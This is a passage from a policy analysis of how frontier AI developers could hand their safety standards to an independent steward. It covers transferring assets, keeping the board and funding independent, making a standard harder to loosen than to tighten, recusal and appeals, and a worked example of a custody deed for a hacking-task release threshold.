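The companies do not appear to have announced the Authority's launch by early December 2026, but their target was the end of the year or early 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a body like FINRA would depend on design choices then being made. The companies have since made the largest of these choices by deciding to proceed without a government supervisor. Membership, testing and enforcement will be harder to change once the Authority has staff, paying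 members and a standard that carries its name.

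## Conditions that would make third-party custody credible

A developer can hand its safety standard to an outside body and still control it, for example by keeping the trademark, choosing the board or threatening to stop paying. Credible custody has to remove all of these means of control, because any one of them is enough. Removing them takes money and time, and the standard may lose some of the expertise of the people who wrote it.

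### Assets the donor cannot take back

The developer should permanently transfer the name, domain, repositories, release keys and hidden test materials to the steward. The steward should check that it has received them before anyone announces the handover. This check might have prevented CNCF's dispute over the NATS trademark.

The steward has to replace the hidden questions it receives, because the engineers who wrote them still know them. Writing new ones and keeping them secret can be expensive. As *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, some biosecurity questions and answers contain information that nobody should publish widely. A steward that held them would need secure computers and vetted staff.

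A permanent transfer also leaves the developer with few remedies if the steward does poor work. The developer can complain, appeal or start a rival standard under another name, but it cannot take back the old one. Some cautious developers may therefore refuse to transfer a standard at all.

Under American trademark law, the owner of a certification mark, which shows that a product meets a standard, can lose its registration if it sells the kind of product it certifies or refuses the mark to a product that qualifies. An AI developer that wanted such a mark on its own models would therefore need someone else to own it.

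### A board and a budget that no developer controls

Nobody whom the standard judges should appoint or remove members of the steward's board. Otherwise, a developer that lost an argument over a threshold could replace the people who decided it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that, for a body that oversees AI auditors, several governments should appoint and remove board members, and many seats should go to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The same rules would suit a steward, although governments that want their own AI companies to succeed may choose lenient members. Staggered terms would slow a takeover of the board. If three of nine seats fall vacant each year, anyone who controlled every appointment would still need two rounds to get a majority.

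Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, have some protection against dismissal. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a separate trust holds their contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must consent before anyone ends one early. Meta initially gave the trust $130 million over six years and cannot take it back. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, so the advance payment only delays when Meta could apply pressure.

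Membership fees have the same limit. The Linux Foundation makes the fees for one of its funds irrevocable, even if a member resigns, but the member does not have to renew. A steward also needs a reserve and a cap on how much any one payer can contribute.

Setting that cap is difficult when there are so few frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions typically start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. If five developers shared a steward's whole budget equally, each would supply 20%. To bring each share down to 10%, the steward would have to raise half its money elsewhere, perhaps from governments, charities or insurers.

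### Separate writers, assessors and certifiers

Different organisations should write the standard, test models against it and certify the results. A steward that did all three could hide a bad test by passing every model, or write a test that only its own staff could run. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop assessors from selling advice to the companies they assess, since an assessor could otherwise fail a model and then charge for help fixing it.

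Separation spreads a small number of experts across more organisations, and the people who write a test may not hear when it goes wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending standards bodies anonymous findings from many evaluations, which would solve part of this problem.

### A harder path for loosening than for tightening

The steward should announce every change to the standard in advance and publish the reasons for it. Changes that loosen the standard should require a larger majority and a longer wait, because a developer is likely to want them just before a launch.

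Loosening a standard can be hard to recognise because a developer can propose an easier test while leaving the limit unchanged. To check for this, the steward could apply the proposed wording to recent results. However the sponsor describes the change, it loosens the standard if any model that failed under the current wording would pass under the new one.

After an accident, a steward may need to tighten a rule overnight. It could do so without notice if the new rule expired after 90 days unless the board confirmed it.

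This procedure will keep some needlessly strict rules in force. A yearly review of the burden each rule imposes and the problems it has caught would give the board a regular chance to remove useless rules.

### Past ties and recusal

Unlike AEF-1's checklist, some European rules cover past jobs. In March 2026 the European Commission drafted rules for the experts it appoints to evaluate AI models, under which it would consider their ties to developers over the previous 12 months. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, calls this weaker than the practice at comparable agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the past five years.

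Uuk would exclude anyone with current ties to any developer of general-purpose AI from evaluating models. From August 2028, a conflicting tie in the previous year would also exclude an expert. Ties from one to three years back would count only if they were to the developer under evaluation, and would not automatically exclude the expert. An engineer who left OpenAI 18 months ago could evaluate a Google model, but the Commission would have to consider the old job before letting the same person evaluate an OpenAI model. Until then, recent employees could become evaluators without these restrictions, because so few other people have the skills.

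Uuk also wants to bar evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment. The ban would weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but it might also deter good applicants and, as Kempf argued about credit analysts, remove a reason to do careful work.

Small organisations can manage recusal. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, has drafted a policy under which people complete a disclosure form every six months and explain any conflict before the board acts, and the minutes record the explanation. A steward would also need substitute board members. If five of its seven members had recently worked for one developer, recusal would leave two people to decide that developer's case.

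### Appeals, oversight and succession

A steward will sometimes be wrong, and a developer that cannot appeal has a good reason not to take part. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. Evaluators who took no part in the original work would review disputed findings. A rich company could still wear down a small steward with appeals, so the steward's decision should stand until the appeal is decided, and there should be a deadline for deciding it.

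People outside the industry need a right of appeal too. If only developers could appeal, a panel would re-examine strict rulings but never lenient ones, and the standard would gradually weaken.

Someone must also be able to act if the steward breaks its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, with a government giving final approval to its standards. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for American agencies to act independently, so a government overseer could expose the steward to political pressure. Limiting the overseer's powers would reduce that danger. It could veto a loosening of the standard or remove a dishonest board member, but it could not write the standard.

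Finally, the steward should name a successor in advance in case it loses its funding, as the CVE list nearly did, and leave copies of the keys and hidden questions with a third party. The successor must not be a company assessed under the standard. Otherwise, the company that donated the standard could regain control of it by helping to drive the steward out of business. Someone should review the arrangement every year, because the successor may have started taking money from a developer.

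### How the main proposals differ

Most published proposals are mainly about who assesses AI models. Fewer deal with who holds the text that the assessors apply.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, that came to about $10 million to $50 million a year for each company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Its income would grow with investment in AI, so its managers would have a mild interest in the boom continuing.

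| Proposal | How assessors get work and money | Who writes the rules | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Companies hire them on standard terms until better payment models exist | The oversight body writes rules for auditors, who also check companies against their own policies | A nonprofit whose standards a government approves |
| Kalkar and colleagues | A fund administrator assigns and pays them from compulsory company fees | Standards bodies | A body that approves evaluators and reviews their work |
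| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse assigns them, with money from opt-in industry fees | The clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum standards | The US government |
| Koivula and Tlaie | A pooled fund selects and pays them | The fund approves evaluation methods | An independent nonprofit runs the fund |
| Appia Foundation | Undecided | Its members | A steering committee |
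| European Union | Developers engage them, and the EU's AI Office plans to score them | The AI Act and its Code of Practice | European Commission |

The biggest disagreement is over whether third-party review should be compulsory. A developer that expects a harsh review can stay out of a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory scheme needs a law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. California will officially recognise organisations that verify AI systems, but will not require any developer to use one.

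The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own safety group, would leave more to the companies. It suggests that they bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This could save scarce assessors for the cases where they would learn most, but the companies would choose those cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues' account in November suggests that little had changed.

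The European plan leaves the choice of evaluator to developers and tries to improve it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for advice on evaluators whom developers engage under the Code of Practice, not the experts the Commission appoints itself. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a plan to score these evaluators on qualifications and independence, though the AI Office says its views may still change. If the office simply averaged the two scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 2 for independence would rank above one with 5 for each. A minimum score for independence would prevent this.

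The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, deals most directly with a shared text. It turns international standards into criteria that an assessor can check, and its founding members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Appia Foundation, members write the criteria in working groups that any member can join. It plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. Appia's host is the Joint Development Foundation, whose *Introduction to Standards for OSS Projects* describes the usual procedure, in which a steering committee approves the final text. The host is unlikely to provide much of a check, since under the charter of another of its projects it mainly confirms that the project follows the host's purpose and policies.

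Nemko Digital, a founding member of Appia, describes joining early as a chance to shape the criteria. That is normal in industry standards, but Nemko also tests and certifies AI systems, so it could later assess companies against rules it helped write. Appia also lets businesses that build on a model reuse existing evidence about it, which saves repeated testing, but one lenient criterion could affect all of those businesses. Appia may produce useful and widely used criteria, but it is not third-party custody, because companies help write the criteria used to assess them.

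None of these plans alone would have stopped Anthropic from rewording its research threshold. Such limits would be better placed with the standards bodies that Kalkar and colleagues rely on than in a company's own policy, but those bodies would need protection from the companies whose experts fill their committees.

### A custody deed for a release threshold

A short deed with invented terms shows how the conditions could work together. In this example, the standard forbids selling a model without extra safeguards if the model completes more than 20 of 100 hidden hacking tasks.

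| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Assets | The developer permanently transfers the name, domain, repositories, keys and hidden tasks to the custodian, which may pass them only to the successor in clause 8. |
| 2. Board | Two governments and a national science academy appoint seven members for single five-year terms. No developer may appoint or remove a member. |
| 3. Money | Payers commit three years' fees in advance. No payer may supply more than a fifth of the budget. The custodian keeps a year's spending in reserve. |
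| 4. Changes | The custodian gives 60 days' notice of every change, with reasons. A change that would let a recently failed model pass needs five votes and the overseer's consent, and does not apply to models tested before the notice. Other changes need four votes. |
| 5. Interests | Members publish their ties to developers over the past three years and recuse themselves where those ties matter. The custodian publishes any attempt by a payer to influence a decision. |
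| 6. Appeals | Anyone affected may appeal to a separate panel, which decides within 21 days. It may correct a result or strike out a faulty task, but may not change the limit. |
| 7. Oversight | A public authority enforces the deed but may not write the standard. |
| 8. Succession | If the custodian closes, a named university institute takes over. No developer may receive the assets. |

A month before launch, the developer's new model completes 26 of the 100 tasks, and the developer asks the custodian to raise the limit to 30%. Under Clause 4, the notice period would end after the launch date, and the higher limit would not apply to a model that assessors had already tested, so the developer has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

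But the developer has a fair complaint, because its logs are evidence that the model passed some tasks by guessing. Clause 6 lets the panel correct the result without changing the limit. If the panel finds that eight of the 26 completed tasks are faulty, the model has completed 18 of 92 valid tasks, or 19.6%, and can go on sale without extra safeguards.

The panel must also check the tasks that the model failed, because reviewing only the tasks the developer complained about could lower the score but never raise it. If the panel finds four faulty tasks among the failures, the result becomes 18 of 88, or 20.5%, and the model is over the limit again.

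Next, the custodian's largest funder threatens to leave unless the custodian loosens the standard. The custodian spends $10 million a year, and this funder supplies $2 million, the most that clause 3 allows. The funder has already committed its fees for the next two years. After that, the $10 million reserve could replace its contribution for five years while the custodian looked for another funder. The threat therefore has little force, and under clause 5 the custodian must publish it.

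A joint boycott would be more dangerous. If three developers that together supplied $6 million a year refused to renew, the reserve would cover the gap for only 20 months. No private deed can prevent such a boycott, but a compulsory fee could.

A few years later, the donor wants the name back, and its new chief executive says the custodian has ruined the standard. Clause 1 prevents the return even if all seven board members agree, and the public authority can enforce the clause. This matters because a donor may slowly win over a board it does not appoint. The only other way for the donor to recover the name would be if the custodian shut down, but under Clause 8 the name would then go to the university institute.

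The donor may still publish a competing standard under another name. If the custodian has ruined the old standard, users have a reason to switch to the new one. A real deed would need more detail than this one. It would also need lawyers in each important market, because trademark rights differ by country.

### Practical objections

Under third-party custody, a standard could lose some of its developers' expertise. Their engineers could still propose changes, but the steward would need its own skilled staff to judge them, and such people are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income. It also suggests letting recent company employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties. These measures would probably not replace all the lost knowledge. The loss would matter most for new kinds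 of tests, which need frequent changes, and least for a settled limit.

Sixty days' notice also raises a worry about speed, since it lasts about as long as one release cycle. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping the goals of an audit stable while letting its methods change quickly. A steward could do the same if it checked whether a new method would pass models that failed under the old one. Some useful releases would still have to wait for a correction. When a rule is being loosened, the delay is deliberate, because it stops a developer from changing the rule in time for a particular launch.

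A custodian that takes no company money can still be biased. Its donors may have their own interests, and a board whose members share one view of AI could ignore dangers that others take seriously. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and frontier companies' employees share so many social ties and ideas about risk that they could form a "monoculture". They also object to the field's focus on catastrophes. One of their examples is a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

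Two of these critics organise a project on measuring AI in everyday use, so they would benefit from a broader focus. But their warning applies to any group whose members share one outlook, including their own. A steward could appoint people with differing views, publish their dissents, and settle on its methods before seeing results.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree on when to release products may break it even if their purpose is safety. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit administrator would help with this. The steward should also keep prices and launch dates out of meetings between companies, and apply the same published rules to developers that do not fund it. A common test is easier to defend under competition law than a joint decision to delay, and the industry-wide slowdown that Hassabis had in mind would probably need a government's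 approval.

The hardest objection is that a steward cannot make anyone adopt its standard. Even a well-funded steward may loosen its rules to keep developers from leaving, since a standard protects people only if developers use it. Outside demand would reduce that pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before buying AI services, especially for health and defence, but acknowledges that some developers sell nothing to governments. Legislators could go further and write a particular standard into an audit law like the one in Illinois. In the meantime, a steward could test publicly available models without the developers' permission and publish the results, but it could not test unreleased models this way.

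### Signs that a steward is independent

Outsiders can check some of these conditions as soon as a developer announces a handover. Trademark and domain registers usually show who owns the name. The steward can publish the names and employers of everyone who can release a new version. If one of them works for the developer, the developer may still be able to change the standard before anyone else can object. The steward's accounts should show what share of its budget comes from the largest funder and how many months it could survive without that money.

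A record of the steward's decisions takes longer to build but reveals more. The steward should publish every request to loosen the standard, including those it refuses, with the requester's name and next model release date. Outsiders could then see whether approvals cluster before launches. They could also ask a second assessor to repeat some evaluations with the same access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for checking audits. If the two assessors disagree mainly about models from companies that fund the steward, that would suggest the funding is influencing the results.

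A ruling against its main funder is the strongest evidence that a steward is independent. If there has been no such ruling, the funder may have obeyed the rules, so it helps to compare how the steward treats the funder and other developers. Suppose a steward refuses half of other developers' requests but grants all four from its main funder. If each of the funder's requests also had an even chance of approval, all four would be approved only one time in 16. That is suspicious, but the funder's requests may have been better.

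The overseer could run a blind test of whether the steward favours its main funder. It could send the steward the same question about the meaning of a rule twice, some months apart and in different words, once in the funder's name and once in a small developer's. Different answers would be strong evidence of favouritism. The steward could prevent this by having a clerk remove the names from questions before the board sees them. Removing names would not work for a question that only one company could have asked, such as a request about an unusual feature of its next model.
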